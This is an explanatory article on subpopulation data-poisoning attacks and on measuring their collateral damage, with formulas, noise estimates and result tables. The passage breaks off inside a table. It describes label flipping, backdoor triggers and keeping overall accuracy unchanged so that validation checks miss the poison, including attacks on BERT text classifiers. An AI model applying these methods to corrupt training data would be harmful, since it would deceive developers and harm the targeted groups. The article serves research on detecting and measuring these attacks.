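# Collateral damage as a test of stealth in data poisoning attacks

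## What is a poisoning attack on one group, and why measure its effect on the rest of the data?

Data poisoning is an attack that changes how a machine-learning model behaves by altering the data it learns from, without touching the finished model. Developers of large models gather data from many sources and cannot inspect every record, so outsiders may be able to add their own examples. OpenAI, for example, trained the language model GPT-2 on web pages whose links at least three users of the forum site Reddit had interacted with, so a person with a handful of Reddit accounts could have added pages. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, when researchers aimed one at software that generates signatures for computer worms.

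Some poisoning attacks ruin a model's accuracy on all inputs, while others target one group of inputs, such as photographs of elderly people, and leave accuracy on the rest mostly unchanged. Researchers often call these targeted attacks stealthy, usually citing as evidence their low collateral damage, which is the accuracy the model loses on inputs outside the group.

### A face classifier that fails on one age group

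In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi, Pousette Harger and Oprea (2020) trained several models to predict a person's gender from a photograph. They used UTKFace, a collection of face photographs annotated with gender, age and race. They left out children under 15 and divided the remaining 20,054 images into three sets. One set of 7,000 was the training data, the photographs and gender labels to which a learning algorithm fits a model's parameters. Another 7,000 went to the imagined attacker, who needs ordinary photographs to work with. The last 6,054 were the test data. Because these aren't used in training, a model's accuracy on them estimates its accuracy on new faces. The simplest model, a network already trained on other images with only its last layer fitted to the faces, reached 84.6% accuracy on the test data.

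The clean model is trained on the untouched data, and the poisoned model is trained by the same procedure after an attacker has added corrupted examples. Damage is a difference between the two. A researcher can train both models and compare them, but a developer under attack has only the poisoned model and no reason to suspect that it is poisoned.

The attacker in this study cannot see the victim's training data or the model's parameters, and can add examples but not alter or delete any. When the researchers chose targets by combinations of race and age, the easiest group to damage was people over 60 whom the dataset records as Latino or Middle Eastern. The clean model classified all of them correctly in the test, and the poisoned model classified 60% correctly. *Special Topics in Security and Privacy*, a set of lecture slides by Oprea and Severi (2021), also reports this result. The largest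 loss among the race and age groups was 40 percentage points at all three attack sizes, which suggests that this over-60 group had very few test images, so the exact figure deserves less weight than the direction of the change. The result is still striking because the model receives only pixels, not a person's age.

### Four families of attack

An age group is only one possible target. Jagielski and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong and which inputs the attacker wants it to handle as well as before.

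| Family | Where the attacker wants errors | Where the attacker wants no change | In the face classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability attack | On all inputs | Nowhere | The program becomes useless for everyone |
| Targeted attack | On a few inputs, known in advance | On every other input | Three particular photographs get the wrong gender |
| Backdoor attack | On any input that carries a trigger, a pattern of the attacker's choosing | On all natural inputs | Anyone who puts on a certain pair of sunglasses gets the wrong gender |
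| Subpopulation attack | On a natural group, including members the attacker has never seen | On everything outside the group | People over 60 get the wrong gender |

Availability attacks are the oldest kind of poisoning attack. In one of NIST's examples, an attacker sends spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter that trains on those messages starts to block legitimate mail too. Such attacks are easy to notice because the attacker doesn't try to preserve any of the model's performance. According to NIST, developers can usually detect them by monitoring standard performance measures such as accuracy.

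A targeted attack requires a victim the attacker can name beforehand. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. The attacker has no control over the app, so they corrupt the detector's training data until the detector misclassifies it. The detector should still classify other apps as it did before.

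Backdoor attacks can affect many more inputs, but the attacker must add a trigger to each one. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced these attacks in *BadNets*, where they trained a street-sign classifier that read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign bore a special sticker. Accuracy on signs without a trigger fell by less than 1%. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) also treats triggered inputs as a group, describing them as a subpopulation that the adversary constructs, and points out that validation on untriggered data may therefore show little or no loss.

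A subpopulation attack targets a group that already exists. The model fails on its members as they normally appear to the camera, and the attacker doesn't need to do anything at that moment. The attack must also work on members who appear in none of the attacker's photographs. Jagielski and colleagues contrast their work on this point with an earlier attack on an image classifier by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which targeted a chosen set of pictures of green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not check whether the classifier also failed on green cars outside the set, so their result provides little evidence about green cars as a group.

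The attacker defines the group with a filter function, which returns 1 for members and 0 for the rest of the data. The filter can use annotations, such as an age above 60, or a clustering algorithm, which groups inputs with similar features so that the attacker can pick one cluster. A subpopulation attack becomes a targeted attack if the filter selects a single input, and an availability attack if it selects every input. This is why Jagielski and colleagues call their attack an interpolation between the two. NIST classifies it as targeted poisoning, which is reasonable for small groups because both attacks leave most inputs alone. However, this classification obscures the requirement that a subpopulation attack work on unseen members of the group.

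The idea first appeared in a short 2019 paper, *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* by Jagielski, Hand and Oprea, which already included the name, the filter function and both measures of damage. The experiments used a small neural network to predict, from a single table of census records, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Adding 78 poisoned records, under 1% of the training set, cut accuracy on one cluster from 100% to 7.74%. A 2020 paper with the same title, by Jagielski, Severi, Pousette Harger and Oprea, fully formalized the attack, extended it to images and text, and tested existing defences against it. That paper appeared in 2021 at ACM CCS, a computer-security conference, and has become the usual reference for the attack. Researchers still use the attack as a test case, for example in *Like Oil and Water* (2025), a study of the conflict between poisoning defences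 and methods that protect a model's accuracy on small groups.

### Label flipping and the two kinds of damage

The simplest way to poison a group is label flipping, in which the attacker adds ordinary examples from the group to the training data with a wrong label. For example, the attacker might label a photograph of a 70-year-old man "woman". With enough such photographs, the model learns to misclassify faces like his.

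The poisoning rate, written α, is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean training points in the target group, so α = 1 means one poisoned photograph for every clean one in the group. An attack can therefore have a high poisoning rate even if the number of poisoned points is small compared with the whole dataset. When the researchers retrained every layer of a larger version of the face classifier, 29 poisoned photographs, equal to about 0.4% of the 7,000 training images, raised the error rate on one cluster of faces by 50 percentage points.

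Target damage is the rise in error rate on the target group from the clean model to the poisoned model. For the people over 60 in the earlier example, it was 40 percentage points. Collateral damage is the corresponding rise for all inputs outside the target group. If the clean model misjudges 15 of every 100 faces outside the group and the poisoned model misjudges 16, the collateral damage is one percentage point. Jagielski and colleagues compute both on test data, so target damage covers group members whose data the attacker never had. They consider an attack successful if it causes large target damage and small collateral damage with few poisoned points.

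On the census records, an attack with α = 2 lowered the model's accuracy from 91.4% to 76.7% for Black women whose education ended with high school. A bank or employer using such a model would treat that group worse than before, while the model's accuracy for other people might barely change.

### Why damage to the rest came to stand for stealth

The link between preserved accuracy and stealth goes back at least to the backdoor work of 2017. Gu and colleagues imagine a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model but does not fully trust it. The customer tests the model on labelled data they have kept back and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a target, which might come from their own knowledge of the task, a simpler model trained in-house or a contract. An attacker inside the firm therefore has to keep accuracy at or above that target. Gu and colleagues compare this with an earlier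 attack on collaborative training, in which poisoning 10% of the data made a model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. They judged that a validation set would probably expose that model before anyone used it. *Poisoning attacks*, lecture notes by Severi and Oprea (2021), explains that the attacker keeps performance on clean data indistinguishable from that of a normal model so that the defender will not notice the attack.

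Suciu and colleagues brought the term collateral damage into this argument when they studied targeted attacks. They asked that poisoned samples be inconspicuous both individually, meaning that each resembles ordinary training data, and collectively, meaning that together they do little harm to the model's other predictions. Low collateral damage meets only the collective requirement, so a person who inspects the training data might still spot the poisoned samples. They also argue that limiting collateral damage matters for a reason unrelated to stealth, because people lose trust in a classifier that makes many mistakes, and an attack on a model nobody relies on achieves little.

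The assumption is still current. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) describes targeted attacks as harder to detect because they cause no significant drop in performance. This is sound for a developer who routinely checks only overall accuracy, since an unchanged figure gives them no reason to look further. It may not hold for somebody who uses a different check.

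Even for that developer, the argument applies less well to a subpopulation attack than to a backdoor. A backdoor attacker wants every natural input to keep its correct answer, so overall accuracy on ordinary test data measures what the attacker is trying to preserve. An attack on people over 60 targets natural inputs, some of which will usually be in the test data. Errors on those inputs lower overall accuracy even when there is no collateral damage. The attack therefore passes the accuracy check only if the group is also small enough that these errors don't noticeably change the overall figure.

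*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes an attack on a whole class, trucks, in a classifier of vehicle sounds. Trucks made up about 3% of the training examples. Relabelling 48 of them as cars, which changed 0.5% of all training labels, led the model to classify 95.7% of test trucks as cars, yet overall accuracy was 87.6% both before and after. Errors on a class that makes up 3% of the data can lower overall accuracy by at most three points. The measured loss of zero is still slightly odd, since misclassifying nearly all the trucks could have reduced accuracy by as much as 2.9 points. The clean model may already have misclassified many trucks as something other than cars, or ordinary variation between training runs may have masked the loss. A developer who checked the trucks separately would have found the failure at once, but an overall accuracy of 87.6% gave no reason to check them.

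## How is collateral damage calculated, overall and cluster by cluster?

To calculate collateral damage, a researcher needs a clean model, a poisoned model, a set of test points with correct labels, and the filter function that separates the target group from the rest. Jagielski and colleagues write collateral damage (C) and target damage (T) as one expression under two conditions:

C = E[ 1(A(D ∪ P)(x) ≠ y) − 1(A(D)(x) ≠ y) | F(x) = 0 ]

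T = E[ 1(A(D ∪ P)(x) ≠ y) − 1(A(D)(x) ≠ y) | F(x) = 1 ]

Here x is an input and y is its correct label. D is the clean training data, P is the set of poisoned points, and D ∪ P is the two combined. A is the learning algorithm, so A(D) is the clean model, A(D ∪ P) is the poisoned model, and A(D)(x) is the clean model's label for x. The function 1(...) equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so it counts errors. F is the filter function. E is an average over inputs as they naturally occur, and the vertical bar means "given that", so C averages only over inputs outside the target group and T only over its members.

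In the attack on people over 60, a 30-year-old woman is outside the targeted group. If the clean model classifies her photograph correctly and the poisoned model does not, the expression in square brackets is 1 − 0 = 1. If the reverse happens, it is 0 − 1 = −1. If both models are right or both are wrong, it is 0. C is the average of these values over everyone outside the group. Researchers estimate C on test data, so the precision of the estimate depends on the number of test points.

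The formulas also assume that A always produces the same model from the same data. Neural network training doesn't, because it starts from random values and goes through the data in random order. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether larger models are easier to poison, therefore defines damage as an average over the clean and poisoned models that the algorithm could produce with different randomness. It measures damage as the fall in accuracy, which equals the rise in error rate. This definition captures the poison's effect better, because the difference between a single pair of models also includes chance differences between their training runs.

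### From the two damages to overall accuracy

A developer usually looks at overall accuracy, which combines C and T in proportions set by the size of the target group. Let γ be the group share, the fraction of all inputs that belong to the group, and let N be the number of test points. The group contains γN points, and the attack adds T × γN errors there. The other (1 − γ)N points gain C × (1 − γ)N errors. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

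fall in overall accuracy = γT + (1 − γ)C

This is an identity, so it holds for any attack and any model as long as all the quantities come from the same test points.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 points in 100 clusters of 100 points each, and an attacker poisons one cluster with T = 50% and C = 1%. The poisoned model makes 50 new errors among the 100 points in the target cluster and 99 new errors among the 9,900 points outside it. These 149 errors lower overall accuracy by 1.49 percentage points.

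Two thirds of this fall comes from points the attacker did not intend to harm. A small percentage of a very large group is still many points, and in this example any collateral damage above about 0.5% adds more errors than misclassifying half the target cluster. When the target group is small, the fall in overall accuracy mostly measures collateral damage, because the target group can contribute at most γ, which is one percentage point here.

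If a paper reports the fall in overall accuracy, the target damage T and the group share γ, a reader can rearrange the identity to calculate C as (fall − γT) / (1 − γ). In the example this is (1.49 − 0.50) / 0.99, or 1%. Rounding can make the result unreliable if the paper gives accuracy only to the nearest percentage point.

### How researchers divide the data into groups

C depends on which data points the filter function includes in the target group. Jagielski and colleagues define the group in two ways, which they call FeatureMatch and ClusterMatch.

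FeatureMatch selects the inputs whose annotations match values the attacker chose. For the face photographs, the researchers combined the dataset's five race categories with four age bands (15 to 30, 30 to 45, 45 to 60, and over 60), which makes 20 possible groups. For the census records, they combined education, race and gender, and dropped groups with fewer than 10 or more than 100 data points. Gupta and colleagues also use annotations, forming a group for every combination of answers to m yes-or-no attributes, which gives 2^m groups with no overlap. Their internet comments have 32 groups and their celebrity photographs have 8.

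ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The attacker first trains a network on the data they hold, as a stand-in for the victim's model. They run each input through this network and record the values in its last layer before the output. These values, called features, describe the input in the terms the network uses to classify it. The researchers tried six layers of an image classifier and found the last one best, because its clusters were the easiest to attack.

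The attacker shortens the long list of features with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Jagielski and colleagues keep ten of these directions, then use k-means to divide the points into 100 clusters. The algorithm places 100 centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. To classify an input that was not used in the clustering, such as a test point, the filter computes its features, reduces them to the same ten dimensions and checks whether the target cluster's centre is the nearest one.

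The clusters only roughly match categories that a person would choose. Among the faces, one cluster contains mainly older white men, and another contains mostly older women. Two studies can report different collateral damage for the same model merely because they group the data differently. If a poisoned model fails on both clusters and the attacker targeted the cluster of older men, the errors on older women count as collateral damage. If the attacker instead used an age annotation to target everyone over 60, most of those errors count as target damage, and C is lower.

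The number of clusters matters for a similar reason. With k clusters of equal size, γ is 1/k. The figures below assume 10,000 test points and an ideal attack with T = 50% and no collateral damage.

| Number of clusters (k) | Test points in each cluster | Fall in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 points |
| 50 | 200 | 1 point |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 points |
| 400 | 25 | 0.125 points |

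With too few clusters, each is so large that even a precise attack on one noticeably lowers overall accuracy, and with too many, each contains so few inputs that the attack achieves little. Jagielski and colleagues tried 50, 100, 200 and 400 clusters, found little difference, and reported all their results for 100. At 400, some clusters had no test points, which makes the damage to them impossible to calculate. This can happen even when the average number of test points per cluster is adequate, because clusters vary in size.

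### One figure for each attack, or a table of every cluster

Collateral damage "per cluster" can mean two things. Researchers may attack each cluster in turn and calculate a single C over everything outside it. With 100 clusters, this gives 100 values of C, each an average over the other 99 clusters. Or, for each attack, they may record the damage to each of the other 99 clusters separately, which shows where the errors fall.

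Collateral damage can be recorded cluster by cluster in a square table. The entry in row i and column j, M(i, j), is the rise in error rate on cluster j when the attacker poisons cluster i. The diagonal entries, M(i, i), are the target damages, and the other entries in row i are the collateral damage from poisoning cluster i. The attack's overall collateral damage, C, is the average of those other entries, weighted by cluster size. With 100 clusters, 9,900 of the table's 10,000 entries measure collateral damage.

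The table requires no more training than the single figures, because the poisoned model classifies every test point in either case. The researcher only has to sort the errors by cluster before counting them. Jagielski and colleagues publish a much shorter summary, which gives the mean C of the five attacks with the greatest target damage for each dataset and model. This averages over the clusters outside each target and then over the attacks, so four attacks with no collateral damage and a fifth with 5% would have the same mean as five attacks with 1% each. Gupta and colleagues print heatmaps of damage by group for different models and attack strengths, but these show the damage to each group when it is the target, which corresponds to the diagonal of the table.

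An average over 99 clusters can hide severe damage to a few of them. In the invented example, C = 1% means 99 new errors outside the target cluster, however those errors are distributed among the other clusters.

| Where the 99 outside errors fall | Target cluster | Two neighbouring clusters | Other 97 clusters | C | Fall in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 50% | 1% each | 1% each | 1% | 1.49 points |
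| In the two neighbours | 50% | 50% and 49% | 0% | 1% | 1.49 points |

C and overall accuracy are the same whether the errors are spread evenly or all fall in two neighbouring clusters. An even spread gives the attacker what they wanted without much harm to any group outside the target, while concentrated errors badly harm both neighbours as well as the target.

There is reason to expect some clustering of errors. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, point out that a model that misclassifies a group surrounded by other data will unavoidably misclassify some of the surrounding points too. They studied linear classifiers, which can only separate two classes with a flat boundary, so the effect may be weaker in a flexible network. Readers can't check for clustering if a study reports only the mean. Reporting the largest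 entry in each row as well would add one number per row.

### New errors and new corrections

Each entry in the table, like C itself, is a net figure. A point that the clean model classifies correctly and the poisoned model gets wrong adds one error, and a point that changes the other way removes one. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which studies the replacement of an old model with a new one, calls a change from right to wrong a negative flip and a change from wrong to right a positive flip. It defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the total number of inputs. If the clean model is treated as the old model and the poisoned model as the new one, C is the negative flip rate outside the target group minus the positive flip rate there.

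The 99 net errors in the example could therefore be 99 new errors and no corrections, or 1,040 new errors and 941 corrections. In the second case, the two models differ on a fifth of all points outside the target group, yet C is still 1%.

Poison can directly correct some of a model's errors. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of older men labelled "woman". The model becomes more likely to answer "woman" for similar faces. It now mislabels some older men outside the target cluster, but correctly labels some older women whom the clean model classified as men. These new errors and corrections cancel in the calculation of C, even though the poison caused both. Changes can also cancel between clusters, if one loses 20 points of accuracy and another of the same size gains 20.

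C is negative when corrections outnumber new errors. Jagielski and colleagues report a mean C of −0.29% for one of their film review classifiers, so the poisoned models were slightly more accurate outside the target groups than the clean model. This difference could be due to chance, so it does not by itself show that poisoning improved accuracy.

A count of all flips still misses some changes. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) treats two predictions as consistent whenever both are wrong. In a task with ten classes, the clean model might call a truck a car and the poisoned model might call it a ship. This is neither a negative flip nor a positive flip, and C does not change. Prediction disagreement, the fraction of inputs to which two models give different labels, includes this case. In a task with two classes, each input has one wrong label, so disagreement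 equals negative flips plus positive flips.

### How much sampling error is there?

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a different accuracy. The typical size of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of test points. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points for 10,000 test points and 5.8 percentage points for a cluster with 48 test points. A measured accuracy of 80% on that cluster is therefore compatible with a true accuracy between about 68% and 92%.

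Clusters of this size are common in the research. In their 2019 paper on census records, Jagielski and colleagues list five attacked clusters of 16 to 59 samples. They excluded groups with fewer than 10 samples as too small to support conclusions, but 10 is a lenient limit. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 12.6 points for a group of 10 and 10 points for a group of 16. This uncertainty does not threaten their main finding for the largest effects, such as a fall from 100% to 7.74%, but it would hide a collateral effect of two or three points in a single cluster.

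The comparison is more precise if both models classify the same test points, which is how researchers normally calculate C. Hard points that both models misclassify and easy points that both classify correctly then cancel out when the error rates are subtracted. If b is the number of new errors and c the number of corrections among n points, the standard error of the difference is approximately √(b + c)/n when b − c is small compared with n.

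For the 9,900 points outside the target cluster, the difference in accuracy between two separate samples at 80% accuracy would have a standard error of 0.57 points. With paired data, the standard error depends on how many answers changed. With 99 new errors and no corrections, it is only 0.1 points, so a C of 1% is ten times its standard error. With 1,040 new errors and 941 corrections, it is 0.45 points, so the same C is just over twice its standard error. Two studies could therefore report the same C on the same number of points, one with very strong evidence and the other with rather weak evidence. A reader can't tell them apart unless the studies also report both counts, b and c.

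On a small test set, even a loss of several points may prove little. Suppose a poisoned model makes 13 new errors and 7 corrections on 150 test inputs outside the target group, a net loss of 4 points. If each changed answer were equally likely to be an error or a correction, 20 changes would include at least 13 errors about 13% of the time. A real loss of 4 points would matter to anyone who relied on the model, but 150 inputs are too few to establish that the poison did harm outside the group or to rule it out.

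### How much do two clean models differ?

The poisoned model comes from a separate training run, so it can differ from the clean model for reasons unrelated to the poison. Retraining noise is the difference between two models trained on the same data with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. Picard (2021), in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained an image classifier with 500 seeds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracies around 90.5% were as common as accuracies around 91.0%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the best and worst of 50 seeds differed by 0.5 points, according to a summary of Picard's results in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). A researcher who trained one clean and one poisoned model could easily find a C of half a point even if the poison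 had no effect.

To find where this variation comes from, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times. Test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. But runs that did well on one half of the test images did no better than average on the other half. Jordan estimates that true accuracy, on an unlimited supply of similar images, varied by only about 0.03 points. The runs were almost equally good and differed mainly in which images they happened to misclassify.

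For tasks with two classes, Jordan shows that this variance on a test set of n examples is approximately the error rate divided by 2n. The approximation assumes that the trained models are well calibrated as a collection, so that among images that 70% of the models label "cat", about 70% are cats. The formula accurately predicted the variation across 511 two-class tasks that Jordan built from CIFAR-10. The difference in error rate between two independently trained models has twice the variance, or the error rate divided by n.

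At an error rate of 20%, the difference between two clean models therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.45 points on 9,900 test points, 4.5 points on a cluster of 100, and 6.5 points on a cluster of 48. The cluster figures are rougher, because calibration over the whole test set doesn't guarantee calibration inside each cluster. They may also be too low for small groups. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained 50 networks on US census data and found that the gap in error rates between men and women varied far more from run to run than overall performance did. They attribute this to less stable predictions on under-represented groups.

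Jordan also cites earlier findings that two independently trained networks disagree on about as many inputs as they each get wrong. Two clean models with a 20% error rate would then disagree on roughly 1,980 of the 9,900 outside points, with about half the changes in each direction. The 1,040 new errors and 941 corrections in the example are therefore nearly what a researcher would see without poison. Only the surplus of 99 errors needs an explanation, and retraining noise alone would produce at least that many extra errors a little more than 1% of the time.

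The figure of 0.45 points equals the paired standard error for that case because, when true accuracy hardly varies between runs, retraining noise and paired sampling error both reflect which points each model happens to miss on this test set. Adding them would count the same noise twice.

Some models vary in true accuracy, and a larger test set doesn't help with that. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on a task of recognising paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. A clean and a poisoned copy of a model as unstable as the larger BERT could differ by several points on every test set. At the other extreme, a regularised linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10 varied by less than 0.01 points, because its training has a single best solution. The face classifier trains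 only its last layer, which is close to this case, so its retraining noise should be small.

Using the same seed for both models does not reliably remove random variation between them. Adding poisoned points lengthens the training set, which changes the order in which the algorithm processes the examples. Ganesh and colleagues identify this order as the main cause of variation between groups. Other researchers have found different main causes, and Jordan's experiments suggest that almost any tiny change at the start of training can produce the full amount of variation.

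The sound method is to train several clean and several poisoned models and average the results. In the example, averaging three independent pairs would reduce the noise in C from 0.45 to 0.26 points. The 2019 experiments on census records averaged three trials. A researcher can also fill in a row of the damage table for two clean models, treating one as poisoned, to see how much "damage" appears in each cluster without an attack. When repeated training is impractical, Ganesh and colleagues suggest comparing the same model after successive passes through the training data, since they found that this variation is a good proxy for the variation between runs.

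### False alarms among 99 clusters

When a reader scans a full row of the damage table for the most harmed clusters, some of the 99 will look bad by chance. If a researcher tests each cluster at the usual 5% level and the poison has harmed none, about five will still appear to be harmed. The probability of at least one false alarm is over 99% if the tests are independent. Across all 9,900 off-diagonal entries of the table, there would be about 495 false alarms.

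Selecting the worst clusters to report has a similar effect on target damage. Suppose that 100 attacks all failed completely, each on a cluster with 48 test points and an error rate of 20%. The largest apparent damage would still be about 16 percentage points, from retraining noise alone. The largest effects that Jagielski and colleagues report are much larger than this, but smaller ones among the "worst five" or "worst ten" clusters may be partly due to selection.

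Holm's correction is a standard way to control false alarms. The researcher ranks the results from most to least significant and applies the strictest threshold to the first. For 99 clusters and an overall level of 5%, the first p-value must be below 0.05/99, or about 0.0005. The second must be below 0.05/98, and so on until one fails. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) used this correction for the seven main tests in a study of poisoned documents in a system that answers questions about UK building rules. With seven tests, the first threshold is much less strict, at 0.05/7, or about 0.007.

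Moderate damage to a cluster is hard to establish statistically. Suppose 20 answers change in a cluster of 100 test points, about as many as retraining alone would change at a 20% error rate. A single test at the 5% level detects damage only if at least 15 of the 20 changes are new errors, a net loss of 10 points. After the correction for testing 99 clusters, the most damaged cluster needs at least 18 new errors among the 20 changes, a net loss of 16 points.

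Two neighbouring clusters that each lost half their accuracy would easily pass this test. A loss of one percentage point in every cluster would not show in any single table entry, where the noise is more than four times as large. It would show only in the average over all 9,900 points, where, with three pairs of models, it would be nearly four standard errors above zero.

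## How much damage outside the target group have experiments found?

In experiments that Jagielski and colleagues published in 2021, most of the poisoned models lost 0.3 to 2.9 percentage points of accuracy outside the target group, and one kind of model gained slightly. Inside the group, the average loss reached 61.6 points. Later studies also report small losses outside the group, but some measure a different quantity.

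### Seven classifiers, attacked one cluster at a time

The 2021 experiments used the face photographs and three other datasets, which the researchers divided in the same way into training data, data for the attacker and test data. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, supplied 25,000 images for training, 25,000 for the attacker and 10,000 for testing. The victim and the attacker each had 12,500 reviews from IMDB, a collection of 50,000 film reviews that a classifier sorts into positive and negative. The fourth dataset was the census records, which the paper calls UCI Adult.

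The researchers trained a small and a large model on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the small model was an image network trained from scratch, and the large one was VGG-16, a network already trained on other photographs, with every layer retrained. Both face classifiers also used VGG-16, but training changed only the last layer's roughly 8,000 parameters in the small version and all 134 million parameters in the large one. Both review classifiers used the language model BERT, with training limited to the final layers in the small version. The census model was a tiny network with ten hidden units.

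The researchers used label flipping to attack one of the 100 clusters at a time and trained a new model for each attack. Because retraining BERT was slow, they attacked only a sample of the review clusters. For each type of model, they averaged the results of the five attacks that did the most damage to the target cluster. The table gives these averages for α = 1, or one poisoned point for each clean point in the cluster.

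| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | Target damage | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 80.3% | 32.7% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large | 86.3% | 61.6% | 1.3% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Small | 84.6% | 13.2% | 0.3% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Large | 96.3% | 38.5% | 2.9% |
| Census records (UCI Adult) | Small | 83.7% | 34.3% | 1.4% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Small | 88.9% | 2.9% | −0.29% |
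| Film reviews (IMDB) | Large | 91.3% | 12.9% | 0.53% |

Wherever collateral damage was positive, the error rate rose 13 to 47 times as much inside the target group as outside it, so the attacks were well targeted. Target damage was greater in large models than in small ones on all three datasets where both were tested, but collateral damage did not consistently increase with model size. It was about the same for both sizes on CIFAR-10 and almost ten times as high for the large model on the face dataset.

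The 2.9-point increase in error for the large face classifier is worse than it looks because the clean model misclassified only 3.7% of faces. The poisoned models therefore made nearly 80% more mistakes on people the attacker was not targeting. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the 1.4-point increase added only about 7% to the existing errors.

More poison did not necessarily cause much more collateral damage. At α = 2, average target damage to the large review classifier rose from 12.9% to 30.3%, but Jagielski and colleagues recorded at most 0.99% collateral damage for any of these attacks. A poor choice of cluster made the attack less precise. When the attacker formed the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different kind of network from the victim's, target damage to the large model fell to about 16%, with collateral damage of up to 2%.

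All these figures are for label flipping against clusters. For groups defined by annotations, such as people over 60, the paper reports only target damage, so it is unclear how much the attack harmed everyone else. The paper also reports only target damage for a stronger attack on the small face classifier, in which the researchers optimised the poisoned photographs instead of just mislabelling them. This raised average target damage on ten selected clusters from 8.4% to 38.6%.

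### Counting the errors

Jagielski and colleagues report rates, which can be converted to approximate numbers of errors. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the five worst-hit clusters averaged about 121 of the 25,000 training images. If they made up the same share of the 10,000 test images, each had about 48 test images. Target damage of 32.7% is then about 16 new errors inside the cluster, and collateral damage of 1.4% on the other 9,952 test images is about 139 net new errors.

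The next table repeats this arithmetic for the other models. The review counts assume that the researchers tested on the 25,000 reviews left after the split. The table omits the census records because the paper doesn't state the sizes of their three parts.

| Data and model | Test points in the target cluster | New errors inside | Net new errors outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 48 | 16 | 139 |
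| CIFAR-10, large | 72 | 45 | 129 |
| Faces, small | 41 | 5 | 18 |
| Faces, large | 33 | 13 | 175 |
| Film reviews, small | 343 | 10 | −72 |
| Film reviews, large | 272 | 35 | 131 |

In five of the six rows, roughly 3 to 14 new errors fell outside the target group for every one inside. As in the invented example with 100 equal clusters, this is because the targets are so small, at about 0.5% to 1.4% of the data. An attacker may not care, because the harm to any one of the other clusters can still be slight. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the 139 errors outside the target would come to about 1.4 per cluster if spread evenly over the other 99 clusters, but the paper doesn't report how they were distributed.

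### How much of the loss is retraining noise?

Jagielski and colleagues report no comparison of clean models with each other, either in the main text or in the appendix. Such a comparison would have shown how much models differ without poisoning. Their tables of damage also have no error bars.

Jordan's approximation for two-class tasks gives a rough estimate. Averaging five attacks helps less than one might expect. The paper lists a single clean accuracy for each model, which suggests that the researchers compared all five poisoned models with the same clean one. If that clean model happened to do unusually well on the test data, all five attacks would seem to cause extra damage, and averaging would not remove the error.

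For the large face classifier, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.19 points for the average collateral damage. The measured damage of 2.9 points is 15 times as large, so ordinary retraining noise can't explain it. The estimate would be wrong only if the classifier were unstable in training, like the larger of Jordan's two BERT models.

The results for the film reviews are much less certain. Test-set noise alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. Adding the variation in true accuracy that Jordan found for the smaller BERT model, though on a different task, raises it to nearly 0.3 points. The gain of 0.29 might therefore appear even if there were no effect, and the loss of 0.53 is only about two standard deviations from zero.

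CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so Jordan's two-class formula doesn't strictly apply, but other researchers have measured the noise directly. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of network on clean CIFAR-10 data in each of two experiments, with three runs per network. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.3 points or less in five of the six cases and 0.7 points in the sixth. The losses of 1.3 and 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 would be at least four standard deviations above zero if the standard deviation were 0.3 points or less, but unremarkable if it were 0.7. These networks differed from those in the 2021 study, and three runs give only a crude estimate, but the poison still seems likely to have caused most of the 139 errors.

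The census result is probably real too. Even with only 5,000 test records, a loss of 1.4 points would be about three standard deviations. The 0.3-point loss on the small face classifier could be a real effect or noise. Jordan's formula gives noise of about 0.4 points, but this classifier trains only its last layer, so its actual noise should be well below that.

Choosing the "worst five" clusters may also have raised the collateral figures a little. A poisoned model that trains badly for reasons unrelated to the poison makes more errors both inside and outside the target group, and ranking attacks by target damage slightly favours such models.

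### Damage to each class in one attack

*Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2022) describes an attack meant to make a CIFAR-10 model classify trucks as airplanes, and reports the results for all ten classes.

| Class | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Truck (target) | 51.14 |
| Deer | 5.27 |
| Dog | 3.32 |
| Cat | 2.29 |
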